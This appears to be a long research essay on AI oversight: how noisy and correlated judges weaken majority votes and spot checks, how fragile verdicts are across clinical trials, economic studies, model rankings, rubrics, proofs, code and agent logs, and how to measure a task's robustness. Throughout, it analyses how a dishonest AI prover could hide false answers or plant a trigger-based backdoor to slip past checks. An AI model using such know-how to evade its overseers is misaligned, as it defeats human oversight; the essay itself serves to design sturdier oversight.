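An overseer therefore needs to know how inconsistent a judge is on each question. The average rate doesn't show whether the inconsistency comes from occasional slips, which more answers can correct, or from questions that have no stable answer.

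### How much experts disagree

Rubric grading gives some idea of the noise in work close to oversight. On HealthBench, physicians have an F1 score of 0.67 against one another. If yes and no were equally common, that score would mean that two physicians disagree on about a third of the criteria, as they would if each independently got the answer wrong about 21 percent of the time. With noise of around 20 percent, a task with a margin of 16 percent needs about 215 checks, and a task with a margin of 1 percent needs too many to be practical.

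The lawyers' rubric scores in the study by Yang and colleagues were little better than guessing, a result that is harder to interpret. Noisy scoring would produce it, but so would a rubric that left out what made the better answer better. Starace and colleagues' automated judge had an F1 score of 0.83, which roughly indicates how well a 2025 model could predict an expert's answers, although a current model might do better.

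None of these figures measures how often the same expert would change her own answer, which matters if one person does all the rechecking. The physicians' disagreement is relevant if the verifier sends each recheck to whoever is available. That disagreement could overstate one physician's inconsistency, since two people may hold different but stable views about what counts as adequate advice. An overseer could measure both disagreement and inconsistency by giving several physicians the same questions twice, some weeks apart.

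### Majority votes and the number of independent judges

Chen and colleagues leave it as an open problem to turn their suggestion of redundancy, a majority vote over rephrased questions or several people, into a theoretical model. The usual argument for such votes assumes that the judges err independently. If each of n judges is wrong with probability e, below one half, then

probability of a wrong majority ≤ exp(−2n(½ − e)²).

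The bound falls exponentially as n grows, and the true probability is often lower than the bound. If each judge is wrong 20 percent of the time, a majority of three is wrong 10.4 percent of the time, a majority of nine 2.0 percent, and a majority of twenty-five 0.04 percent. With majority voting, even fairly unreliable judges could supply the nearly consistent answers that a spot check needs.

Shared errors weaken the argument. If every pair of judges has the same correlation r between their errors, the variance of the share of judges who are wrong is

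e(1 − e)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r).

This equals the variance for n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, a number called the effective number of votes. As n grows, it approaches but never exceeds 1/r. By this measure, a million judges count as no more than 100 independent ones if the correlation is 0.01, and as about five if it is 0.2. The formula comes from survey statistics, where it is associated with Leslie Kish and describes how much less information a survey yields when its respondents resemble one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies it to panels of AI judges.

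*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* uses the formula to examine the majority vote that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed for debate. The post is unreviewed, and its author says nobody who works on debate protocols has checked it, but its calculations rest on standard results and are easy to reproduce.

The post's main example is a blind spot that all the evidence shares. Suppose 99 lawyers each answer 5 percent of questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, the majority will practically never be wrong. But if all their errors come from one cause, such as a statute that changed after they trained, all 99 are wrong on the same 5 percent of questions. The majority is then wrong as often as any single lawyer, and hiring more lawyers with the same training does not help.

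In a milder and more realistic version, the old statute might affect only 1 percent of the questions, while each lawyer also makes independent mistakes on 4 percent of the others. Each lawyer is again wrong about 5 percent of the time, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.19, so the panel has about five effective votes. Five independent lawyers would produce a wrong majority about 0.1 percent of the time, but the panel does so about 1 percent of the time.

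The effective number of votes can therefore be too optimistic. It describes the typical spread of the votes, whereas a majority fails only when an unusually large number of judges err at once. The post addresses this with Cantelli's inequality, a standard bound on how often a quantity can stray far above its average. For a very large panel, it gives a worst case of

r·e(1 − e) / (r·e(1 − e) + (½ − e)²).

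If judges each err 5 percent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.01, the majority could be wrong on up to 0.23 percent of questions. A hundred independent judges with the same error rate would produce a wrong majority on fewer than one in 10^37 questions. A given amount of correlation is most damaging when it comes from a shared blind spot, where a rare condition makes about half the judges err together.

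Spot checks do not expose errors that human judges share. A prover that has learned to predict lawyers' answers will record the answer that follows an outdated statute if that is the one the lawyers learned, and any lawyer with the same training will confirm it. The spot check only tests whether the recorded answer matches the judge's, so a wrong answer passes when the prover and the judge make the same error.

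### Shared errors among language models

Researchers have measured correlated errors more thoroughly in language models than in human experts, partly because a large panel of models is easy to assemble. The results apply directly when models replace human judges, and they show how far a real panel's errors can be from independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In one collection of test results, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so the mistakes that a better judge still makes may be ones that other good judges also make.

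*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine AI judges, which Kish's formula converts to 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1 percent, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these shared errors, the judges labeled something a contradiction when it was not. Some of the 51 items may have a faulty reference label, which would make correct judges appear to share an error and inflate the measured correlation. A study of this kind therefore needs especially reliable labels.

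Shared errors make majority voting less reliable, as a test on Colombian law shows. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but voting could not identify which one. If 15 models were each right 75 percent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time.

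Choosing judges with different backgrounds seems a natural remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 models from five families on true-or-false claims. They call it *false agreement* when two models both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, with correlation ρ between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

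p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models wrongly accept false claims 10 and 5 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 0.5 percent of the time. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to about 2.5 percent. The highest possible rate is 5 percent, reached when the other model shares all of the better model's errors.

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading their judgments from internal activity. But false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another method it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The models' individual error rates mattered about as much as the correlation, and false agreement ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across pairs. Reading internal activity instead of text answers reduced false agreement from 13.3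 to 9.1 percent, but only because the readings were more accurate, since their errors were just as correlated. An overseer choosing a second judge should therefore give accuracy at least as much weight as a different background.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to people. Human experts have more varied experience than models trained on similar text, but experts within a profession, such as law or medicine, often learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. Recchia and colleagues warn about human biases that can lead many evaluators to err in the same direction.

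### Whether anyone can test independence

When all the judges give the same answer, they may be right or they may share an error. Their answers would be identical in both cases, so asking the same judges more questions can't show which is true. This is also why the vote that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed needed some outside reason to believe that the evidence was independent.

Researchers can sometimes prove that two models share an error without knowing the correct answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. One of the claims must be false, so two models that each accept both claims share an error. The fraction of claim pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on false agreement, and the researchers call this bound the *consistency floor*.

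The floor misses judges who are wrong but consistent. If both models wrongly reject "smaller" and accept "larger", their answers look just like correct ones. In the study, as much as 37 percent of what two models' text answers both accepted was false, while the floor could certify at least 11 percent. Gorbett and colleagues prove that these answers alone cannot give a better lower bound. The best upper bound is the share of pairs in which both models accept the same claim. For two competent judges who agree on nearly everything, that share is close to 100 percent, so the bound is almost uninformative.

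An overseer could use the same test with people, for example by asking two lawyers whether clause 212 contradicts a definition and, some weeks later, whether the clause and the definition are compatible. The test would work best on careless judges. Experts who have thought a question through rarely contradict themselves, so their shared errors would mostly be consistent, and the test would miss them.

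Questions with known answers can reveal errors that judges share. If two judges are never wrong together on 3,000 such questions, an overseer can be 95 percent confident that they share an error on fewer than one in a thousand questions from the same source. That bound doesn't cover questions from other sources. Questions with known answers are often easier than the rest, and a prover that can influence what the judges see has good reason to look for shared errors on questions the test didn't cover.

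Signs of shared error also transfer poorly to new subjects. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false agreements from the models' internal activity. On datasets similar to its training data, it ranked a false agreement above a correct one 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On new datasets, the rate fell to 64–66 percent.

The post on correlated evidence suggests a partial defense. An overseer could estimate the correlation from many past debates with the same prover, calculate the worst case, and refuse to rely on a vote when it is too high. This requires knowing the right answers in those debates. A patient prover could also behave well until the estimate was low, as the post acknowledges.

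Independence therefore has to come mainly from how people gather the evidence. Two laboratories that measure the same quantity with different instruments give better reason for confidence than two reviewers who read the same summary, regardless of how correlated their past answers are. Many kinds of oversight may have no such separate routes to an answer. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that much AI alignment research consists of tasks with no clear criteria, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They warn that debate and similar methods may fail on such tasks because these methods lack a good way to combine correlated evidence.

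### Limiting the total error instead

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving distinguishes random mistakes, which asking enough questions can reduce, from systematic ones, which can be avoided only by asking different questions. His approach assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but it makes no assumption about which questions those are or whether the errors are independent.

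The protocol is a debate in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions as unreliable. Whenever the judge answers a marked question, Bob may replace the answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim survives errors on any fraction ε of the questions.

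For example, suppose a contract passes if most of 99 answers are favorable, each of the 99 questions is equally likely to be asked, and ε is 5 percent, so Bob can change four answers. Correct answers would give the contract 49 favorable ones, so it should fail, but people share a misunderstanding about four of the other clauses, which raises the count to 53. Bob marks those four, corrects the answers, and Alice loses. However, he can also change correct answers. To be sure of passing, a sound contract therefore needs at least 54 favorable answers, four more than a bare majority, to allow for possible human error.

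Bob's rule has to cover too many possible questions for him to write it out. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. For each question, Cliff outputs whether to reject the answer, and the overseer resets Cliff every time so that it can't adapt to earlier questions. Random test questions show whether Cliff rejects too many answers. Cliff would need to have worked out in advance which human answers are unreliable, which Irving concedes could be very hard. He also leaves open what happens when the debaters have limited computing power.

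The value of ε remains an assumption, and it depends on which questions count. Overseers can collect the questions that trained debaters actually ask. A reply to the post suggests comparing ordinary judges' answers to them with better answers obtained with more resources, such as teams of specialists with more time. The comparison would catch errors from haste or inexperience but miss any that the specialists share with the judges, so the resulting estimate of ε could easily be too low.

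## Which realistic tasks are robust

An estimate of how often judges err is useful only if we also know how many wrong judgments it takes to change a task's verdict. That number depends mostly on how the verdict combines individual judgments. Some verdicts pool many pieces of evidence, as when a reviewer asks whether most studies favor a treatment. Others fail on a single error, as a mathematical proof does. Chen and colleagues and Brown-Cohen and colleagues both expect that a sensible verdict based on human judgment will not depend on a few answers.

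Researchers can test whether a task is robust by taking real data and searching for the fewest changes that reverse a conclusion. They have done this for clinical trials, economic studies and rankings of language models, usually for reasons unrelated to AI oversight. The margins given here for rubrics, policy audits, contracts, code and agent logs are calculated from a plausible procedure, and a different procedure would change them.

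### Clinical trials and literature reviews

Suppose an AI system has read the research on a drug and claims that it prevents heart attacks. Li and colleagues use the example of a majority vote over published papers. If 66 of 99 papers support the claim, the vote has a margin of about 16 percent and a sensitivity of 3.9. Both values are computed on the assumption that the literature mostly agrees.

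Medical reviewers more often combine the results of several trials in a meta-analysis. Each basic judgment is then about one patient, such as whether she had a heart attack during the trial. The usual verdict is whether the difference between the groups is statistically significant. By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time.

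The *fragility index* is the number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a trial's result to lose statistical significance. *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile* argued for the index using 399 trials from leading medical journals, with a median size of 682 patients. The researchers calculated it by changing patients in the group with fewer events from "no event" to "event", one at a time, until the result was no longer significant.

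For example, suppose 115 of 1,000 patients taking a drug have heart attacks, compared with 150 of 1,000 taking a placebo. The difference is significant (p = 0.021). Six more heart attacks in the drug group would raise the p-value above 0.05, so the fragility index is 6, or 0.3 percent of the 2,000 patients.

Real trials are often about this fragile. Xing and Lin (2022), in *Empirical assessment of fragility index based on a large database*, examined studies from the Cochrane Library, a collection of medical reviews, and found that changing one participant's outcome removed statistical significance in about 20 percent of those with significant results. Itaya, Isobe and colleagues (2022), in *The Fragility of Statistically Significant Results in Randomized Clinical Trials for COVID-19*, found a median fragility index of 4 in 47 trials with 138,235 participants in total. In a trial of 700 patients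 with an index of 4, an auditor would have to recheck about 370 outcomes to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of four false entries.

Significant results often remain fragile even after trials are pooled. Atal, Porcher and colleagues (2019), in *Fragility Index of Meta-analyses*, analyzed 906 Cochrane meta-analyses, of which 400 had significant results. Those 400 had a median fragility index of 12, and 29 percent had an index of 5 or less. In 43 percent of them, changing the outcomes of fewer than 1 percent of participants would have removed significance. These are worst-case figures because Atal and colleagues could choose which patients in which trials to change, but a dishonest prover could do the same.

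For oversight, the fragility of nonsignificant results matters more. A prover that falsely claims a drug works must alter enough of the true outcomes to make a nonsignificant effect significant. The reverse fragility index is the number of changes this takes. *Recurring low statistical robustness in orthopaedic surgery*, a review of 84 fragility studies, reports a typical value of 5, compared with 3 for the ordinary index. Atal and colleagues found that their 506 nonsignificant meta-analyses were about as fragile as the significant ones.

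A stricter threshold would help. In the example, if the drug group really had 121 heart attacks, hiding just one would make the result significant. Suppose the verifier relied on spot checks only when the reported p-value was below 0.001, and ordered a full audit when it was between 0.001 and 0.05. The prover would then have to hide 20 heart attacks to avoid the full audit, and an auditor who rechecked about 280 of the 2,000 patients would probably find at least one of them. However, many correct claims would need the full audit, since trials with p-values just below 0.05 are common.

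A result can also lose statistical significance while the estimated benefit hardly changes, so a low fragility index doesn't show that a few patients could make a helpful drug look harmful. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses after removing trials that journals had later retracted. Significance changed in 16.0 percent of the meta-analyses and the direction of the effect in 8.4 percent. The size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7 percent.

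These were real failures of evidence, and nobody had picked the retracted trials to do the most damage, so a liar could probably do more. But every meta-analysis in the sample contained at least one retracted trial, so the figures do not describe medical research in general. Small meta-analyses were affected most, with the odds of a change in direction 2.6 times as high with 10 trials as with 20 or more. These small meta-analyses most need a full review, and they also take the least work to review because a reviewer can check all 10 trials.

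### Economic studies

Economists usually estimate the average effect of a policy from surveys or official records. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, asked how many observations someone would have to delete to reverse such a finding. There are about a billion ways to delete four observations from 400, and testing them all at one second each would take 33 years. They instead approximated how much each observation affects the result, deleted the most influential ones together and reran the analysis.

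In a study of microcredit in Mexico, one observation out of about 16,500 determined whether the estimated effect on household profit was positive or negative. In the Oregon Medicaid study, which followed people who gained public health insurance, deleting less than 1 percent of the data reversed the sign of some estimated health effects. But some other economic findings survived the removal of 5 or even 10 percent of the data. Economic research therefore has no typical margin of robustness that an overseer could assume.

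More data doesn't necessarily make a result robust. Suppose a program raises the incomes of a million people by an average of 0.02 standard deviations, and individual gains follow a bell curve. The t-statistic, which divides the estimated effect by its standard error, is 20, about ten times what significance requires. But the top 1 percent of gains contribute about 0.027 standard deviations to the average, so without them it would be negative. Broderick and colleagues show that this sensitivity depends on the size of the effect relative to the variation between observations, and doesn't disappear as the sample grows.

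A prover can alter data instead of deleting it. If nothing limits the profit it may record for a household, it can move the average as far as it wants by changing one number, so the margin is zero. Capping the values would prevent this but would not make a weak effect robust. When Broderick and colleagues trimmed extreme values in a study of Progresa, a Mexican cash-transfer program, the results did not necessarily become less sensitive.

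They advise researchers to be more careful about applying sensitive results to other populations, not to discard them. An overseer who fears a dishonest prover has reason to be stricter, because such a prover would falsify exactly the few observations that decide the result.

An empirical paper also depends on judgments about method, such as which years to include or which comparison group to use. Researchers now use AI to rerun published studies with many alternative choices. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), when a claim's published t-statistic was 2.7 times as large, the share of reruns that supported the claim was about 20 percentage points higher. A large t-statistic therefore gives some protection against debatable choices of method, but much less against someone who can pick which observations to change.

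How well a finding holds up in reruns also depends on what it claims. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports ten such assessments. For one paper, the typical rerun gave an effect 88 percent as large as the published one, and only the statistical significance did not hold up. For another, the typical effect was 7 percent as large, and for a third it had the opposite sign. "The policy helped" and "the policy raised income by 12 percent" can have very different margins even when they come from the same data, so a prover should have to state which claim it is defending.

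### Rankings from human votes

Many developers use public rankings to compare language models. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a score θᵢ so that

probability that i beats j = 1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

Such a ranking seems likely to be robust because it uses tens of thousands of votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) adapted Broderick and colleagues' method to find votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. They then recalculated the scores without those votes to confirm the change.

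| Data | Judge | Deletions that changed first place | Share of votes or matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |
| NBA basketball | None (match results) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |

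These numbers are upper limits, because the method can miss a smaller set that would work. Reversing a vote usually has more effect than deleting it, so a prover that falsifies votes might need only about half as many.

In the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, the second-placed model lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets carry a lot of weight in a Bradley–Terry model because it assigns them a very low probability. The two leading models were versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores, so the result is weak evidence about whether either was better than a model far down the list. Huang and colleagues found that rankings were more sensitive when scores were closer. Although the Arena votes cannot settle first place, an overseer may be able to use them to get a robust answer about whether a new model is among the best ten or clearly better than last year's.

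Of the AI rankings that Huang and colleagues tested, only MT-bench's survived the removal of 1 percent of the votes. MT-bench uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert human judges. Huang and colleagues suggest that other sites could ask voters how confident they are, filter out uninformative prompts and send specialized questions to qualified judges. But MT-bench compared only six models, so its robustness may partly reflect a wider gap between the top two.

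If a false ranking of MT-bench required 92 false votes, rechecking about 110 votes would expose at least one of them 95 percent of the time. If 46 were enough, it would take around 210 checks. On Chatbot Arena, with only two false votes to find, it would take about 44,600. These figures assume that a second judge would always agree with an honest vote, which is unrealistic for prompts that ask for poems or film recommendations.

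### Rubric totals and policy audits

A rubric adds up many judgments, so usually no single one decides the grade. Suppose a piece of work needs 50 of 100 points to pass, and the prover claims 60. If the work should fail, more than 10 of the claimed points must be false. If the overseer picks at random from the criteria the prover says the work meets, weighting each by its points, the chance of picking a false one is at least one in six. The sensitivity is therefore about 6, even if a few criteria carry most of the points. About 17 checks would expose a false claim 95 percent of the time if graders were consistent, but it would take roughly 200 with as much noise as the physicians' disagreements suggest.

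This would still save a lot of work on the largest *PaperBench* rubric, which has 1,963 criteria, but for a medical rubric with 30 criteria it would be easier to check everything. Zheng and colleagues set the medical pass mark at the physicians' average of about 10 criteria, so a typical physician's answer would have almost no margin. And if a rubric contains a criterion that must never fail, such as "does not recommend a dangerous drug combination", that criterion alone can decide the verdict.

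Content-policy audits show how much the wording of a claim matters. Suppose an AI system moderates a million posts and claims that at most 1 percent of those it left online break the rules. If the true share is 3 percent, the system must have mislabeled at least 2 percent of the posts in its record. An auditor who rechecks about 150 random posts will probably find a false label. Without the system's record of labels, the auditor would need a sample of about 500 to distinguish a 1 percent share from a 3 percent share.

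The claim that *no* post contains instructions for making a weapon is false if even one post is mislabeled, and an auditor would have to read 950,000 of the million posts for a 95 percent chance of finding that post. A platform could publish both claims in the same report, but random checks would support only the first.

### Verdicts that one error decides

A proof written for human readers is correct only if every step is correct. If it has 300 necessary steps, its sensitivity is 300. Suppose a liar makes one randomly chosen step false. The proof is then always wrong, but each step has only a 1 in 300 chance of being the false one, so an inspector who checks a single step has a 1 in 300 chance of finding it.

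Grouping the steps into lemmas doesn't reduce the sensitivity, just as grouping clauses into chapters didn't for the contract. Adding a second independent proof doesn't either. A liar would then need an error in both proofs, but it can pair step 1 of one with step 1 of the other, step 2 with step 2, and so on, which gives 300 separate pairs of errors that would each overturn the theorem. The simplest defense is still to check one proof completely.

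Security reviews have the same structure. For each of a program's 20,000 functions, a reviewer might ask whether an attacker could misuse it, and call the program secure only if every answer is no. The sensitivity is then 20,000. It could be far higher in practice, because two functions that are harmless on their own may be dangerous together, and 20,000 functions form about 200 million pairs.

The legal contract and code that must always work also belong here. For code, a capable opponent can greatly reduce what the human has to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate about a large set of code changes, in which one AI system defends the code and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for some input. The defender traces the calculation, the reviewer disputes one call to a software library, and the defender cites the library's documentation.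 The reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version of the library. A person then only has to check which version is installed.

This works because the reviewer found the bug. If the code is so tangled that neither system can find it, the obfuscated arguments problem returns.

### Ways to make fragile tasks robust

Tests can give a claim about code overlapping evidence. Suppose an AI system writes a program together with 1,000 tests, and says what each test checks. A computer can run the tests, so a person only has to judge whether a test checks the behavior it is supposed to. If 50 good tests cover each requirement, a defect can survive only if the system has misdescribed all 50 tests for some requirement. Those 50 are 5 percent of the total, which lowers the sensitivity to 20, and a person who reads about 60 random tests will probably find one of them.

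Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that the prover supply enough tests to be convincing together even if no single test is. But the 50 tests might all rest on the same misreading of the requirement, or miss a defect that affects very few inputs. Passing 3,000 random trials gives 95 percent confidence that a program fails on fewer than about one input in 1,000. But a malicious author could make the program misbehave only after receiving a secret 128-bit code, which random testing would essentially never find. Tests can therefore make "this program usually works" a robust claim without ruling out a backdoor.

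An overseer checking a contract could separate serious defects from minor ones. Suppose 200 of the 5,000 judgments concern matters such as payment and liability, and the other 4,800 concern clarity or formatting. A lawyer makes the 200 judgments herself. The other 4,800 make the contract unacceptable only if they include more than 240 defects, and the verifier relies on spot checks only if the prover reports at most 48. To pass off an unacceptable contract, the prover must hide at least 193 defects, and about 73 random checks would find at least one of them 95 percent of the time. The lawyer makes about 273 judgments instead of 5,000.

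The plan saves work by not requiring every passage to be right. Tolerating minor defects is usually reasonable, but the plan also assumes that somebody can recognize the serious questions beforehand. A definition on page 3 may look like a formality and still determine who pays for an accident. If the prover does the sorting, it can lie about one important question and classify that question as minor. Sorting by fixed rules, such as treating every definition and every clause about money as serious, would be safer but would leave the lawyer more to read.

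A third option is to replace the human judge with a program. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that they had certified it the day after its release, following several independent checks.

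A person who spent one minute on each line would need more than 140 working years, and skipping a single necessary line would leave the verdict in doubt, so random checks would be useless. The computer checks every line, so the proof's enormous sensitivity doesn't matter. People still have to confirm that the formal statement at the top expresses the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is short enough for many mathematicians to read in full.

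Programmers can use the same approach when they can state precisely what their software should do. A computer then checks a proof that the code meets this specification, and people check only the specification. The specification for a sorting program takes a few lines, but one for a hospital's record system might run to hundreds of pages, and one wrong line could again allow a serious failure. A contract is even harder to check this way because no program can settle how a court would read "reasonable effort".

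### Agent logs

An AI agent that works for days can leave a log of thousands of actions, and claims about that log differ in structure. A single action can make the claim "The agent never accessed a private file" false, but a program can check this claim without a human judge if the computer records every file access. The claim "The agent's analysis was sound" is more complicated, because the agent's early decisions determine what its later ones are about.

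Suppose a log has 2,000 steps. The first five are decisions about the data and method, and the rest are smaller decisions. The analysis is acceptable if all of the first five are right and most of the other 1,995 are reasonable. If two thirds of those smaller decisions are reasonable, the sensitivity is about 9, with 1 from each of the five early steps and 4 from the majority vote. The margin is still zero, because one false answer about an early step reverses the verdict.

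Spot checks that treat all steps alike would need 1,900 judgments to find that one false answer 95 percent of the time. It would be much better to judge the five early steps directly and check about 17 of the others, or 22 in total. Low sensitivity with a zero margin suggests that a few identifiable steps carry most of the risk, and that reviewing those steps in full would make the rest of the task robust.

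In a real log, the important decisions may be hard to recognize. At step 412, an agent might write one line of code that excludes everyone with missing income data, removing most of the people a policy harmed. For data analysis, an overseer could have another system rerun the work with each choice changed, as researchers do with published studies, and send a person only the choices that affect the conclusion. But the overseer would have to trust whoever lists the alternatives, and this method can't be used for actions that nobody can repeat, such as negotiating with a supplier.

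### Research advice

Some useful judgments do not come with a procedure. For example, an AI system could give a researcher good advice about which experiment to run next without being able to break that advice into claims a person can check. It is also unclear what a margin would mean here.

Jacob Pfau, who has worked on debate at the UK's AI Security Institute, has proposed studying this with a dataset of "proof advice" problems. Each problem asks whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater can present a different, correct proof, so checking the mathematics doesn't settle the question. The honest debater has to argue about which proof an author would find natural or clear, much as an adviser has to argue about which experiment is promising.

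The answer is in the textbook, so researchers could score the debates exactly, which they can't do with most real advice. They could also see how often an honest debater finds an argument that still holds despite a few mistakes. Pfau notes that it is unclear what independent evidence would look like here. A debater might say that theorem Y appears two pages earlier, that most authors use it and that the alternative is longer. All three reasons may depend on the same belief about how mathematicians write textbooks, so they could fail together.

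### How the tasks compare

"Robust after redesign" means that a stricter threshold, a different claim or full review of certain steps would let an overseer check the rest by sampling.

| Task | How judgments combine | Margin or sensitivity (ρ) | Main threat | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 99 papers, 66 in favor | Majority | 16%; ρ = 3.9 (computed) | Papers that share a flaw | Robust |
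| Clinical trial or meta-analysis | Significance test | Often below 1% (measured) | A few false outcomes near the threshold | Robust after redesign |
| Economic study | Sign of an average effect | From one observation in 16,500 to more than 5–10% (measured by deletion) | Weak effects and extreme values | Unknown until someone measures it |
| First place in a model ranking | Bradley–Terry scores | At most 0.003–2.7% (measured by deletion) | Nearly equal leaders | Robust after redesign |
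| Long rubric | Weighted total against a pass mark | ρ = 6 for a claim of 60 with a pass mark of 50 (computed) | Scores near the pass mark; criteria that must not fail | Robust after redesign |
| Policy audit: few violations | Share below a limit | 2% if the true share is 3% and the limit is 1% (computed) | Ambiguous posts | Robust |
| Policy audit: no serious violation | AND | 0; ρ = number of posts (computed) | One hidden post | Not robust |
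| Proof checked by people | AND | 0; ρ = number of steps (computed) | One false step | Not robust |
| Proof checked by a program | AND, with no human judge for the steps | No sampling needed | A formal statement that means something else | Robust after redesign |
| Security review | AND | 0; ρ = number of functions or more (computed) | One overlooked weakness | Not robust |
| Code that must usually work | Overlapping tests | 5%; ρ = 20 with 50 tests per requirement (computed) | Tests that share a mistake | Robust after redesign |
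| Code that must always work | AND | 0; ρ = number of parts (computed) | A rare or deliberate trigger | Not robust, unless a program can check a proof |
| Contract, every clause | AND | 0; ρ = 5,000 (computed) | One bad clause | Not robust |
| Contract, minor defects only | Number of defects against a limit | 4% (computed) | A serious clause classed as minor | Robust after redesign |
| Agent's analysis | AND for early steps, majority for later ones | 0; ρ = 9 (computed) | An early choice that nobody notices | Robust after redesign, if people can identify the key steps |
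| Research advice | No agreed rule | Unknown | Reasons that rest on one assumption | Unknown |

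## How to measure the robustness of a task

Most of the margins given so far for oversight tasks come from arithmetic on invented numbers. A small team could measure them instead. The team would need a procedure, about 100 real cases, answers it can trust, and a program that recomputes the verdict whenever someone changes an answer.

The team should finalize the procedure before it looks at the cases, and draw the cases at random from the work that overseers would have to check. It should include cases on which experts disagree, even though trusted answers are hard to get for them. Those cases probably have the smallest margins, so leaving them out would make the task look more robust than it is.

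Applying a rubric of 40 yes-or-no items to 100 cases produces 4,000 questions. If two experts answer each one independently and take two minutes per answer, they need about 270 hours in total, plus the time a third expert needs to settle disagreements. The program logs every judgment query with its exact wording, the material the judge saw, the answer and the time it took. Several ordinary judges also answer the questions for some of the cases, so that the team has a record of the mistakes people really make. Other experts then judge each piece of work as a whole, without the rubric. If they often disagree with the verdict based on the trusted answers, the rubric is a poor test of the work, even if the margin is large.

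One hundred cases give only a rough estimate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives θ(1 − θ)/τ² as the number of human labels needed to estimate a share θ with a standard error of τ by plain random sampling. If a fifth of all cases are fragile, 100 cases give a standard error of 4 percentage points. An AI judge could label more cases, but this saves human work only if correcting for its mistakes takes fewer human labels than the plain sample would.

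### Random, realistic and worst-case changes

Suppose the team is grading policy reports. Its rubric has four items worth 10 points each, twelve worth 3 and twenty-four worth 1, for a total of 100, and a report needs 60 to pass. One report clearly passes with 85 points, meeting all four 10-point items, eleven of the 3-point items and twelve of the 1-point items.

The easiest test is to change answers at random. If a program reverses three of the 40 answers, the report fails only if all three are 10-point items, which happens in 4 of the 9,880 possible sets of three. A team that ran a thousand random trials would probably never see the verdict change, and might wrongly conclude that three wrong answers can't change it.

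Real mistakes are less evenly spread. The 10-point items might ask for broad assessments, such as whether the analysis is sound, and judges might get 20 percent of those wrong but only 2 percent of the others. The judges' average error rate would be 3.8 percent. If the errors were independent, the report would fail about 3 percent of the time, compared with only about 0.06 percent if every item had the same 3.8 percent error rate.

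To test realistic errors, the team can rerun the procedure with the answers its ordinary judges gave. It should keep each judge's answers to a case together, because shuffling errors among judges would separate mistakes that occur together, such as three wrong answers caused by one misunderstanding.

Neither test measures the margin, which depends on the most damaging changes. Three wrong answers about 10-point items would lower the report's score from 85 to 55, below the 60 points it needs to pass. No two wrong answers could make it fail, so the margin is 2 out of 40, or 5 percent. If a dishonest prover submits exactly these answers for a report that should fail, at least 26 of the 85 points it claims must be false, which takes at least three false answers.

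### What a search can prove

If the score is a plain total of points, a program can easily find the smallest set by reversing favorable answers, most valuable first, until the report fails. This greedy search, which always takes the single next step that helps most, can fail when one answer can make up for another. Suppose a report must satisfy 20 requirements, and each has two pieces of evidence, either of which is enough. If all 40 pieces are good, reversing any one answer doesn't change the result, which gives a greedy search no way to rank the answers. But reversing both answers about a single requirement makes the report fail.

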